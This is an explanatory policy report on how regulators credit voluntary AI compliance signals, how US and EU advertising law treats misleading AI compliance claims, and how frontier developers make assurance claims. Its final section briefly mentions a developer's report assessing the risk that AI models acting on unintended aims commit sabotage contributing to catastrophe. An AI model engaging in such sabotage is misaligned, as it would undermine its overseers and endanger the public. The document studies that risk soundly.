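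The companies most eager to join were those with the most to gain from fewer visits. An enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 raised a firm's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. Similarly, AI vendors with recent complaints might be the quickest to sign a voluntary code.

### Plants that reported their own violations

Under the EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995, a plant that finds it has broken the law can report itself, correct the violation and commit to regular internal audits. In return, the EPA reduces or waives the penalty. Almost 3,500 plants did this between 1997 and 2003. Some reported paperwork failures, and others reported that they had shipped hazardous waste illegally or lacked required pollution equipment.

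Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, matched 688 self-reporting plants with plants in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. They followed the whole sample of 19,986 plants for up to five years afterwards. They measured conduct by accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as from a ruptured tank, because internal audits ought to prevent such accidents.

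| Self-reporting plants, compared with similar plants | Inspections | Accidental releases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% fewer | 20% fewer |
| Clean record in the previous two years and the year of reporting | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| At least one citation in that time | No detectable change | No clear change (7% fewer, could be chance) |

The lighter treatment in this study seems justified. Plants with clean records had fewer accidents after self-reporting, and inspectors visited them less. Plants with poor records did not clearly improve, and inspectors kept visiting them as before. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) again conclude that the relief was "warranted".

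Toffel and Short could not assign self-reporting at random. A plant may have reported itself because a new manager had taken over, and that manager might have prevented the accidents even if the plant had not reported. An inspector can still use self-reporting to predict which plants are safe, but an agency that persuades more plants to report may not make them safer, since those plants may not have such a manager.

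Toffel and Short attribute the value of self-reporting to how demanding it is. A company has to run an audit system and admit to the regulator that it broke the law, which a badly run company may not dare to do. Most voluntary programmes are much easier to join. An ISO 42001 certificate resembles them in that a vendor can get one without admitting anything to a regulator.

Agencies do not always check whether such trust is justified. Since 1982, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has exempted workplaces with thorough safety programmes and low injury rates from routine inspections. In 2004, congressional auditors found that the agency still lacked the data to assess the scheme fully.

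### Voluntary steps and support for regulation

Signals can also affect whether a regulator gets powers at all. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments in which voters, environmental activists and government officials learned about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and gave their views on government regulation. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules, especially when every company in the industry had joined.

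Wanting less regulation after companies have acted can be reasonable, because less harm is left to prevent. But suppose a law would prevent 60 injuries a year and a voluntary programme prevents 10. The law would still prevent another 50, so people who drop their support for it have overreacted unless the law is expensive. The result for activists and officials is the most worrying, since both groups follow the subject closely and should be harder to impress.

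Malhotra and colleagues studied environmental programmes, so the size of the effect for AI is unknown. If the effect carries over, a code that every large developer signs would weaken the demand for AI legislation more than individual vendors' certificates would. The experiments measured what people wanted, but legislators also respond to lobbying, lawsuits and elections.

### Credit in the EU's AI Act

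The strongest legal credit in the AI Act is the presumption of conformity. The provider of a high-risk system gets it by following a harmonised standard, but only after the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements the standard covers. If Brightlane, the invented vendor of a hiring tool, followed a standard on data quality, it would get no presumption that its tool meets the human oversight requirements.

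The presumption means that an authority that doubts Brightlane's tool has to show where it falls short, whereas Brightlane would otherwise have to explain why its own methods satisfy the Act. The authority can test the tool, and it can also challenge the standard itself as inadequate. Under Article 82, it can demand changes to a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

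An ISO 42001 certificate gives no such presumption. EU market surveillance rules require authorities to take "due account" of accredited bodies' test reports and certificates showing that a product conforms to EU product law, but this does not extend to management system certificates. An official could still decide, as the EPA's inspectors apparently did, that a certified company is a less urgent target. The EU rules also require authorities to choose their checks according to risk, and the company's record of violations is one factor.

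Developers of general-purpose models who sign the Code of Practice get a weaker kind of credit. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission told them what to expect:

- It will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code, which spares them from having to justify their own approach to each duty.
- It may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.
- Developers who do not sign must show in another way that they comply, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information.

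The Commission also promised some patience in the first year, until August 2026, with signatories that could not carry out every commitment at once. Signing takes little effort, so signing alone would be a poor reason for lighter treatment. The Commission's approach makes sense only if it checks whether signatories keep their commitments, and that takes staff.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

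A safe harbour protects firms that follow a named standard, or treats them more leniently. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, as long as it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. The Act does not name ISO 42001, though a company could argue that it qualifies as a recognised framework. A company that discovers the violation through its own testing has the same defence without following any framework.

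A certificate alone is therefore no defence in Texas, because the company must also have found the problem. The EPA's Audit Policy has a similar requirement, but the Texas Act doesn't require the company to report itself, so its protection is easier to get. The protection is also less useful than it sounds, because the Act mostly bans intentional harmful uses of AI, such as deliberate discrimination. A hiring tool that marks down older applicants by accident would probably not violate it. Also, only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation.

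Colorado went further in 2024 with an AI law that required companies to manage the risk of discrimination by high-risk systems. A company that found and corrected its own violation would have had a defence if it otherwise complied with the NIST framework and ISO 42001, or an equivalent. The law never took effect. The governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

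The replacement drops the duties to manage risk and assess impact, which the two frameworks would have helped a company meet. Companies must instead notify people before an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, such as whether to accept their job application. After an unfavourable decision, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days and, as far as is commercially reasonable, offer human review. Developers must give customers documents describing the tool's intended uses and known limits.

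Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the new law mentions no credit for following NIST or ISO 42001, but it describes other protections. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation. Insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms in insurance generally count as compliant. A developer is generally not liable for discrimination if its customer used the tool outside the intended or documented use, so accurate documentation now protects a developer better than a certificate would.

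Colorado repealed its AI Act mainly because of a lawsuit by x.AI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, and complaints that the law was too burdensome. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay parts of its own Act. Voluntary good conduct by AI companies had little to do with the repeal.

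Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless x.AI obtains a court order against it. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on 11 August. A vendor that still advertises ISO 42001 as a "Colorado safe harbour" is promising protection under a law that no longer exists.

### Who enforces the AI Act in late 2026

The European AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can demand documents, test models itself and, if necessary, order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. It also supervises AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

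In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, who also fund research, promote AI in industry and write guidance. A few dozen specialists could read the safety documents of a dozen large developers, but they could not routinely repeat the developers' tests. Repeating tests is the kind of check that exposed false readings in Gujarat.

National authorities supervise most other AI systems, including hiring tools. They can demand technical documentation and training data, and under stricter conditions a system's source code. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices and 3% for most other violations. When setting a fine, authorities must consider whether the company reported the violation itself, the behaviour the Audit Policy rewarded.

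The Act requires each country to provide enough expert staff and to report on its resources to the Commission every two years, but there appears to be no public total of current enforcement staff. Until the high-risk requirements start, national authorities mainly enforce the bans and the transparency rules, so they have had little occasion to treat a certified hiring tool leniently.

No public case appears to show a regulator investigating or fining an AI vendor less because it had a certificate or had signed a code. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, because agencies rarely announce inspections they decided not to make. Innes and Sam found such an effect in the 33/50 programme only by comparing thousands of inspection records, and the EPA had officially denied it. Researchers could do the same for the AI Act if authorities published which companies they inspected, why they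 chose them and what they found.

The clearest public change in AI enforcement so far came from litigation. After x.AI sued, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the 2024 law. The court extended the pause to any replacement passed in that session, until two weeks after it rules on x.AI's request for an order.

### When a claim attracts scrutiny

A signal can also make regulators more suspicious. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to see self-reported violations as a "red flag". One inspector agreed, saying that a plant with one mistake probably had others, while another said that self-reporting would make her less suspicious. Inspections fell on average after self-reporting, but a company cannot know which kind of inspector it will get.

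A public claim also gives officials something specific to check. If Brightlane announces that its training data meet the Act's requirements, an authority that later examines the data can compare them with that claim. EU market surveillance rules list complaints and media reports among the factors authorities consider when choosing what to inspect, so a customer could prompt a check by sending the authority Brightlane's announcement and a set of bad rankings that cast doubt on it. Regulators can also prosecute false claims, and a company that gives an authority incorrect information risks a separate fine of up to 1% of turnover.

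Under Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, a company that sells a component counts as a developer, with a developer's duties, if it designed, marketed or advertised the component for use in important decisions. The attorney general may also refuse the 60-day correction period to a company that knowingly broke the law. A vendor that advertises its product as compliant with SB 26-189 would find it hard to argue that it didn't know about its duties.

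Signing the Code of Practice exposes a developer similarly. The Commission can hold a signatory to detailed published commitments, while a developer that stays out, as Meta did in 2025, has not made them. This exposure benefits the public because it makes signing riskier for a developer that does not intend to keep its word.

A vendor takes on more regulatory risk when its claims are more precise, so a cautious lawyer will prefer "committed to responsible AI" to "our error rate for applicants over 50 is below 5%".

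## The law against misleading compliance claims

Advertising law also makes precise claims riskier for a vendor than vague ones. In the United States, the FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on deceptive practices that covers compliance claims like any other advertising. The EU has separate rules for advertising to consumers and to businesses, and the business rules are looser.

### The American test for deception

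The FTC (1983) set out its test in a policy statement. A claim or omission is deceptive if it meets these conditions:

- It is likely to mislead customers, whether or not it has actually misled anyone.
- The customers it would mislead are acting reasonably.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what customers choose or do.

The FTC judges reasonableness from the point of view of the people the seller is addressing. It would read a drug advertisement aimed at doctors as a doctor would. A personnel manager might know that ISO 42001 is a standard without knowing that its auditors do not test a vendor's model.

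An advertisement can have several reasonable meanings, and the seller is liable if one of them is false. The FTC does not hold sellers responsible for far-fetched readings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But an employer could reasonably take "ISO 42001 certified AI" to mean that an auditor checked the vendor's procedures, which may be true, or that an auditor checked the AI, which is false. Brightlane, the fictional vendor of a hiring tool, could therefore break the law by making this claim even if its certificate is genuine.

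Materiality is usually easy to show for a badge. The FTC presumes that express claims are material and says that information about another agency's findings on a product may be too. A vendor that puts a badge at the top of its home page would struggle to argue that customers do not care about it.

Small print often doesn't stop a headline from being misleading, because a reasonable customer may read only the headline. A seller can also break the law when a deceptive claim leads a customer to make first contact, even if the customer learns the truth before buying. Brightlane therefore could not count on legal protection from sending the certificate's scope statement at the contract stage.

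The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration that customers do not take seriously. This probably protects "committed to responsible AI" on its own, but other claims on the page can remove that protection. When a company defended calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" as harmless exaggeration, the FTC disagreed because the surrounding claims made the phrase more believable. A row of certificates below "Trustworthy AI" could have the same effect.

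### Evidence before the claim

A seller also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. In a separate policy statement, the FTC explains that the amount of evidence needed depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of gathering the evidence and what experts in the field think is enough. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of support, as in "tests prove" or "independently audited", the seller must have at least that support.

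A vendor breaks the American rule if it publishes "EU AI Act compliant" before asking its lawyers which articles apply, even if they later conclude that it complies. The FTC may decide not to pursue a claim that turns out to be true, but it does not have to.

A certificate can be part of the evidence for a compliance claim, but only for what the certifier examined. The FTC does not treat approval by a self-regulatory group as automatic protection. DeepDelver's company published a trust page through Delve. If DeepDelver's account is right, the page listed data recovery exercises that had never taken place, so the company had no reasonable basis for that statement when it published the page. An honest audit a month later would not have changed this.

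### accessiBe and website accessibility

The enforcement case closest to AI compliance marketing concerns the Israeli company accessiBe, which sells accessWidget, a plug-in meant to make websites usable by people with disabilities. The FTC's *Complaint* quotes advertisements promising that a single line of code would immediately meet 30% of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) and that AI would handle the other 70% within 48 hours. Most subscribers bought the standard plan, at $490 a year.

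The guidelines are a technical standard that American accessibility rules rely on. Version 2.1 has 72 criteria at three levels of strictness. For example, a blind person's screen reader must be able to read out a description of each image, and a visitor must be able to use the whole site without a mouse. The FTC counts a site as compliant only if it meets every relevant criterion at the two less strict levels.

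Sites that used accessWidget often did not meet accessibility guidelines. Image descriptions for filet mignon and bison included "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" and "gluten-free item". On one mortgage calculator, a screen reader read out "text" instead of the 20% down payment shown on the page. Some visitors could enter a search box with the keyboard but not leave it. The company's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked by hand.

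The plug-in did not cover PDF files, audio or video unless the customer bought extra services, and accessiBe mentioned this only in its terms of service, blog posts and other minor pages. The company also paid for articles that looked like independent reviews. One cost $1,900, and accessiBe approved the text before publication.

The FTC announced a settlement with accessiBe in January 2025 and made it final in April. The order requires accessiBe to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming without evidence that its automated products make any website compliant or keep it compliant. Each later violation could cost the company up to $51,744.

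The $1 million settlement looks small next to the 167,743 small businesses and industry leaders that the company claimed on its home page to have the trust of. If all of them had paid for the standard plan, sales would have been about $82 million a year, and the settlement would equal less than five days of sales. That sales figure is surely too high, since some users had discounts or free copies. But even if only a tenth of them paid, the settlement would equal only about six weeks of sales.

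The FTC's complaint charges accessiBe with making false "performance claims", although the claims were about compliance. The FTC could treat them this way because the accessibility guidelines consist of criteria that a tester can check one at a time. The EU AI Act will require a hiring tool to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so an authority would have to establish what level is appropriate before it could prove a vendor's compliance claim false.

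### BetterHelp and the HIPAA seal

The online counselling company BetterHelp displayed a seal on its website suggesting that it complied with the medical privacy law HIPAA, next to seals from outside organisations. Customer service staff told people that the company's "HIPAA certification" was at the bottom of its pages. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, no agency or other outside body had ever reviewed whether BetterHelp's practices complied with HIPAA.

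Fisher Phillips' *How Healthcare Organizations Must Vet AI Vendors That Overstate Their Compliance* points out that there is no federal HIPAA certification, seal or registry, so a vendor that claims to be "HIPAA certified" is reporting a self-assessment. The same reasoning would apply to a hiring tool advertised as "AI Act certified". The FTC enforces neither HIPAA nor the AI Act, but it has said that it will hold companies accountable for false claims of HIPAA certification, and it could also bring a case about the phrase "AI Act certified".

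BetterHelp removed the seal in December 2020, when the FTC formally demanded information from the company, according to Choate's *FTC Orders BetterHelp to Pay $7.8M in Adtech Ruling*. In a 2023 settlement, BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million in partial refunds, stop making false claims about certification or HIPAA compliance, and have an independent assessor review its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

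The $7.8 million doesn't show how much a company would pay over a false seal alone, because the FTC did not put a separate value on the seal. The seal was the last of eight counts, and most of the others concerned BetterHelp's use of people's health information. BetterHelp had promised to keep this information private, then passed email addresses and questionnaire data to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. The seal may have made that promise more convincing.

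### False membership of Privacy Shield

Privacy Shield let companies legally transfer personal data from the EU to the United States until the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2020. A company joined by certifying to the US Department of Commerce that it followed the scheme's principles, and the FTC enforced that promise.

The FTC's first three Privacy Shield cases, in 2017, were against companies whose privacy policies said they took part in the program, although they had not finished the certification process. Alston & Bird noted that the settlements brought reporting duties and monitoring but no reported fine. The FTC settled five more cases in 2018. By December 2019, it had brought more cases that year than in the previous two years combined, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Steps Up Privacy Shield Enforcement Actions* (2019), which links the increase to European complaints about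 weak enforcement.

Most of these companies had failed to complete or renew their certification. The FTC completed settlements with five of them together in January 2020. Four had applied but never finished the process, and the fifth, EmpiriStat, had let its certification lapse but kept advertising it. The settlements banned the companies from misrepresenting their membership in this or any similar scheme.

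In 2019 the FTC also sent warning letters to 13 companies that still claimed to belong to Safe Harbor, the scheme Privacy Shield had replaced. The FTC had brought nearly 40 cases under Safe Harbor by 2016. Together with later cases, the total for false or lapsed membership is more than 50, far more than for any other kind of compliance claim in this section.

These cases are easy to bring because an official only has to compare a company's privacy policy with the government's list of members. ISO 42001 has no single official list, although many accreditation bodies and certifiers keep directories. The cases also depended on political will. The successor scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, began in 2023. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)451* (2024) records that the FTC had made no decisions under it by the first review, although several members were under investigation.

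### Claims made to other businesses

Most AI vendors that advertise certificates sell to companies. The FTC's deception test refers to consumers, but the agency also applies it to business customers. In September 2024 it announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against companies that used AI to mislead people or made false claims about it. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen further cases in 2025 about exaggerated or invented AI capabilities. Many of the most recent cases involved claims made to other businesses, and the same standards for deception and evidence applied.

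The FTC has also charged companies that supplied others with deceptive marketing material. If Brightlane gave employers a badge reading "AI Act approved recruitment" for their careers pages, it could be liable for what applicants read there as well as for what it told the employers.

Lawyers disagree about how active the FTC still is. Fleischaker, who works for the law firm Holland & Knight, thinks scrutiny is increasing. Debevoise's *AI Washing* (2026) describes federal regulators as less active under the current administration and notes that the FTC has withdrawn some of its guidance. Fleischaker's count is the stronger evidence, but it ends in 2025. Both firms sell advice on avoiding such cases, so neither has much reason to play down the risk.

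### A proposal that treats some compliance as deception

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement based on the premise that people generally use AI systems to get accurate answers. Under the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company that steers its system's output away from what customers reasonably expect may be deceiving them, even if it is trying to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to address such laws.

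Suppose Brightlane's model predicts that one applicant will do better than another, but the company reverses their order to even out selection rates between men and women, because it thinks Colorado law requires this. If Brightlane keeps advertising "the most accurate ranking on the market", the claim could be treated as misleading under the proposal. The company could reduce that risk by telling customers truthfully what its rankings are designed to achieve. Calling the product "Colorado compliant" would hardly be enough, because an employer could not tell from those words that Brightlane had changed any rankings. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains that obeying the state law would not be a defence.

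Under the proposal, wrong answers caused by technical limits would not break the law by themselves, but understating how often a system gives them still could (Spencer Fane, 2026).

The dispute is often over whether an adjustment makes a tool less accurate. If a model underrates people who have taken career breaks, correcting it makes the ranking both fairer and more accurate, and the FTC's theory would not apply. The theory matters when fairness and accuracy conflict. Colorado is also a weaker example than it was, because its replacement law drops the duty to manage the risk of discrimination.

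The FTC voted 2-0 to publish the proposal, which was still not final when the comment period closed on 31 July 2026. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes it as guidance rather than a rule, so even a final version would leave the courts to decide whether steering of this kind is deceptive.

### The EU blacklist for consumer advertising

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, covers sales to consumers. Its general test resembles the American one, under which a practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to a purchase or other decision they would not otherwise have made. The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, so an authority does not have to show that they affected anyone's decision.

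| Practice on the blacklist | Possible AI example |
|---|---|
| Displaying a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation | An app shows a certifier's logo after its certificate has expired |
| Falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct | A developer says that it has signed the Code of Practice and has not |
| Falsely claiming approval by a public or private body, or breaking the terms of a real approval | A chatbot is "approved by the EU AI Office" |
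| Presenting consumers' legal rights as a distinctive feature of the offer | An app boasts that, unlike its rivals, it lets buyers return faulty products |
| Presenting a legal requirement on all products in the category as a distinctive feature (since 27 September 2026) | A chatbot is "the one that tells you it is AI" |

A company also breaks the rule on approvals if it advertises a genuine approval without complying with the approval's terms. For example, certifiers forbid companies from presenting an ISO 42001 mark as a product certificate, so a consumer app that displayed its maker's mark that way could break the blacklist. No court appears to have decided such a case.

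"CE-tested" is risky for a similar reason. Manufacturers affix the CE marking themselves, but a consumer may well take "tested" to mean that an outside body examined the product. The phrase is easier to defend if a notified body did examine it.

The last rule in the table comes from Directive 2024/825, which the EU wrote mainly against greenwashing. The rule would prohibit advertising a shaving gel as "CFC-free", but its wording is not limited to environmental claims. The directive also bans sustainability labels that are not based on a certification scheme or set up by a public authority. These labels include marks about a product's "social characteristics", a term that can cover human rights and equal treatment. A vendor's own "fair AI" seal on a consumer app might therefore count as a sustainability label, but that reading is untested.

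### EU rules for business customers

An employer that buys Brightlane's tool is not a consumer, so the blacklist does not protect it and the Directive on misleading and comparative advertising applies instead. The directive covers advertising that is likely to deceive its audience and to either affect their economic behaviour or injure a competitor. A court can require the advertiser to prove its factual claims. The directive has no list of automatic violations, so someone has to show that the claim was likely to mislead business buyers.

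Countries can set stricter rules than this minimum standard. Clyde & Co's *The fine print of AI hype* (2025) explains that unfair competition law covers advertising for AI products and that in Germany a company that makes false public claims may be liable to third parties. German competitors can go to court themselves, and a rival with a real certificate has both the knowledge and the motive to challenge a false claim.

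### Testing the phrase "EU AI Act compliant"

If Brightlane puts the phrase on its page in December 2026, the claim may be true of the rules already in force, but many employers would take it to cover the high-risk requirements, which do not apply yet. Under the American test, that reasonable but false reading could make Brightlane liable. A German court would also ask what business buyers were likely to understand. Brightlane could remove most of the risk by stating beside the phrase that the high-risk requirements do not yet apply and that nobody has assessed the tool against them, but the phrase would then lose most of its sales value.

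The phrase could still mislead after those requirements start if the tool is exempt because it was already on sale. "Compliant" would be literally true, but an employer would probably conclude that the tool had met requirements that did not apply to it.

For a minimal-risk product such as a consumer spam filter, "EU AI Act compliant" means little more than that the product avoids practices banned for every AI system. The phrase is harmless in the terms of service, but the blacklist now forbids using it as a headline selling point, because that presents a duty binding all competitors as something that sets the product apart. The FTC could reach a similar result by showing that reasonable customers thought somebody had tested the filter.

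The ban on advertising legal requirements covers only requirements that apply to all products in a category, so it would have less force for a high-risk AI toy. From August 2028, new toys of that kind must meet the Act's requirements, but older designs may stay on sale without meeting them. A toy that complies would then differ from some of its competitors, and its maker could fairly say so.

### How often regulators pursue compliance claims

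The best-known American AI cases mostly concern claims about what a product can do, though no agency appears to publish a count of cases by type of claim.

| Company | Claim | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text is 98% accurate | Performance |
| Cox Media Group and two agencies | Their service targets advertising by listening to conversations | Performance |
| Pieces Technologies | Its clinical software rarely invents facts | Performance |
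| Delphia | It trains its investment AI on clients' data | Performance |
| Global Predictions | It is the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | Regulatory status |
| accessiBe | Its AI makes websites meet accessibility standards | Compliance, charged as performance |

Lustigman and Greenbaum report that Workado's accuracy was about 53% in independent tests, and that Cox Media Group and the agencies paid nearly $1 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment firms, brought the cases against Delphia and Global Predictions, which together paid $400,000. Texas settled with Pieces in 2024, in what Compliance Today (2026) calls the most significant state action on AI so far. None of these companies was accused of falsely claiming to comply with an AI law. No 2026 case about such a claim seems to have become public, apart from private litigation such as the suit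 that names Delve.

Performance claims are easier to challenge than compliance claims. An agency can run Workado's detector on a sample of texts and count the errors. To challenge "AI Act ready", it would have to show what buyers understood by "ready" and that the vendor fell short of it. The AI Act's main requirements are also not yet in force, so few vendors can have broken a promise to meet them.

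Past enforcement does little to deter a vendor that weighs the value of being believed against the expected penalty. A lie about belonging to an official scheme is easy to detect, but in most Privacy Shield cases the company only had to stop. A company that gained $100,000 of business from such a lie could have kept the money even after the FTC caught it. The larger civil penalties apply to companies that violate an order they have already accepted. Loose wording about a real certificate, which is much more common in AI marketing, has so far carried almost no risk of public enforcement.

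Competitors can also challenge misleading compliance claims. According to Debevoise, they can sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a US federal law, and may recover profits and legal fees. They can also complain to the National Advertising Division, an industry body whose decisions are not legally binding. In one of its AI cases, it recommended that the maker of an AI baby monitor stop claiming that the device could ensure infants' safety. A vendor that has paid for a demanding audit has good reason to challenge a rival with a cheap badge, provided that the claims on its own website would hold up to the same scrutiny.

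## Assurance claims by frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also make compliance claims, but they wrote many of the rules they cite. The largest have each published a safety framework, a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models, such as help with making a biological weapon. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. An assurance claim is a developer's statement, with or without outside review, that it manages a model's risks acceptably, the simplest example being "We followed our framework."

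### The forms these claims take

A single product release can include several of these claims. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that chief executive Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. This risk tier reflects OpenAI's own judgement of how much harm a model's abilities could make possible. OpenAI also published a system card describing the model's tests, abilities and safeguards, and a spokesperson expressed confidence that the company complied with California's frontier safety law.

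A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is close to one. The report assesses the risk that Anthropic's models, acting on unintended aims, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and judges it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

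METR has since reviewed other Anthropic reports. METR (2026) assessed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and saw an unredacted version. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR reviewed both versions and expected the public text to change to match the later one. METR (2026) reviewed in the same way a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI that automates AI research. Such reviews can improve a document before the public relies on it, but readers have to check which version the reviewer's opinion covers.

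METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the main reason to doubt the report's conclusions.

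| Form | Example | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework compliance | OpenAI's statement in February 2026 that it complied with California's law | OpenAI |
| Risk tier | OpenAI's "High" cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI |
| System card | The safety report OpenAI released with the same model | OpenAI |
| Safety case, or a report resembling one | Anthropic's 2026 sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, then METR |
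| Outside review | METR's 2026 pilot assessment of four developers | METR, with the access the developers gave it |
| Signature of the EU Code | Anthropic's, from 2025, which the EU has been able to enforce since August 2026 | Nobody at signing; afterwards the European AI Office |
| ISO 42001 certificate | Anthropic's, from January 2025, with a normal term that runs through 2026 | Schellman, an outside certifier |

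Like Eightfold's, Anthropic's ISO certificate covers the company's management procedures and does not show that Claude poses little risk of catastrophe. METR's reviews come closest to assessing that risk. METR does not take payment from developers for this work, but it depends on them for access, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could refuse to cooperate next time.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

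When the EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, the European Commission listed about two dozen signatories to the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign.

The companies presented their decisions on the Code differently. Anthropic described the Code as reflecting values it already held. OpenAI's post announcing that it would sign also promoted its plans for Europe. Google signed while warning that the AI Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI praised the safety chapter but called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and that Europe was on the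 wrong path.

Most large developers signed, so buyers can learn little from a signature about how these developers differ. Meta's refusal is more informative, but it may reflect the company's view of European regulation rather than weaker safety work. The safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models, so a start-up with a modest model promises almost nothing by accepting it. The Commission gives signatories some legal credit, but that credit depends on keeping the commitments.

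### Rules that the developer writes and interprets

A frontier AI developer decides for itself which dangers to measure, how dangerous a model must be before extra safeguards apply, and what those safeguards are. Its staff then decide whether a new model has reached the threshold, usually when the company is eager to release it, and write the report that outsiders read. A company that sells a hiring tool in the EU will also assess its own product, but legislators wrote the requirements and European standards bodies are drafting the details.

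Suppose two developers release equally capable models with identical safeguards. The first promised in its framework to withhold any model that gives amateurs measurable help with a pathogen, and its tests found such help. The second promised only to "consider appropriate mitigations". The first has broken its framework and the second has complied, although both models pose the same danger to the public. A claim of compliance is therefore informative only to readers who know what the framework requires.

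A developer can also change the text of its framework, which is sometimes sensible because a threshold written two years ago may fit today's models badly.

There is a reasonable case for letting developers write the rules. They know more about their models than legislators do, and they can revise a framework faster than a parliament can amend a law.

### How a danger rating can advertise a model

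Vendors of ordinary business software want to tell buyers that their products are "not high-risk", but a "High" cybersecurity rating can be good publicity for a frontier developer, because a model that could help an attacker find weaknesses in software is probably also good at helping a programmer fix them. Nolan describes GPT-5.3-Codex as part of OpenAI's effort to regain the lead in AI coding. A software company choosing a coding assistant could, perhaps correctly, take the rating as a sign of skill.

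A developer's publicity can go further than its assessment. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could carry out cyberattacks from start to finish, and that it was applying the "High" rating as a precaution. Altman said more briefly that the model had reached "high". The two statements could give readers different ideas of what the tests had shown.

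Under OpenAI's framework, the rating brings safeguards that cost money and may slow a release, which makes it more believable than a slogan. The expense also gives the developer a reason to rate a model lower, so a buyer cannot assume that errors in the rating always go in the same direction.

A developer's "High" capability rating is easy to confuse with "high-risk" in the AI Act, which depends mostly on a system's use rather than its abilities. A hiring tool built on a weak model can be high-risk, while a tool for drafting holiday emails is not, even if it runs on a model rated "High" for cybersecurity.

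### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made safety frameworks a legal matter in California from 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Under section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, a large developer must:

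- write, publish and comply with a framework on ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors and the risks from using its models internally;
- review the framework every year and, after a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators;
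- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The law does not set the thresholds or specify how much risk is acceptable. It requires developers to describe their approach to outside assessment but does not require an audit. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the law amounts to requiring developers to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it.

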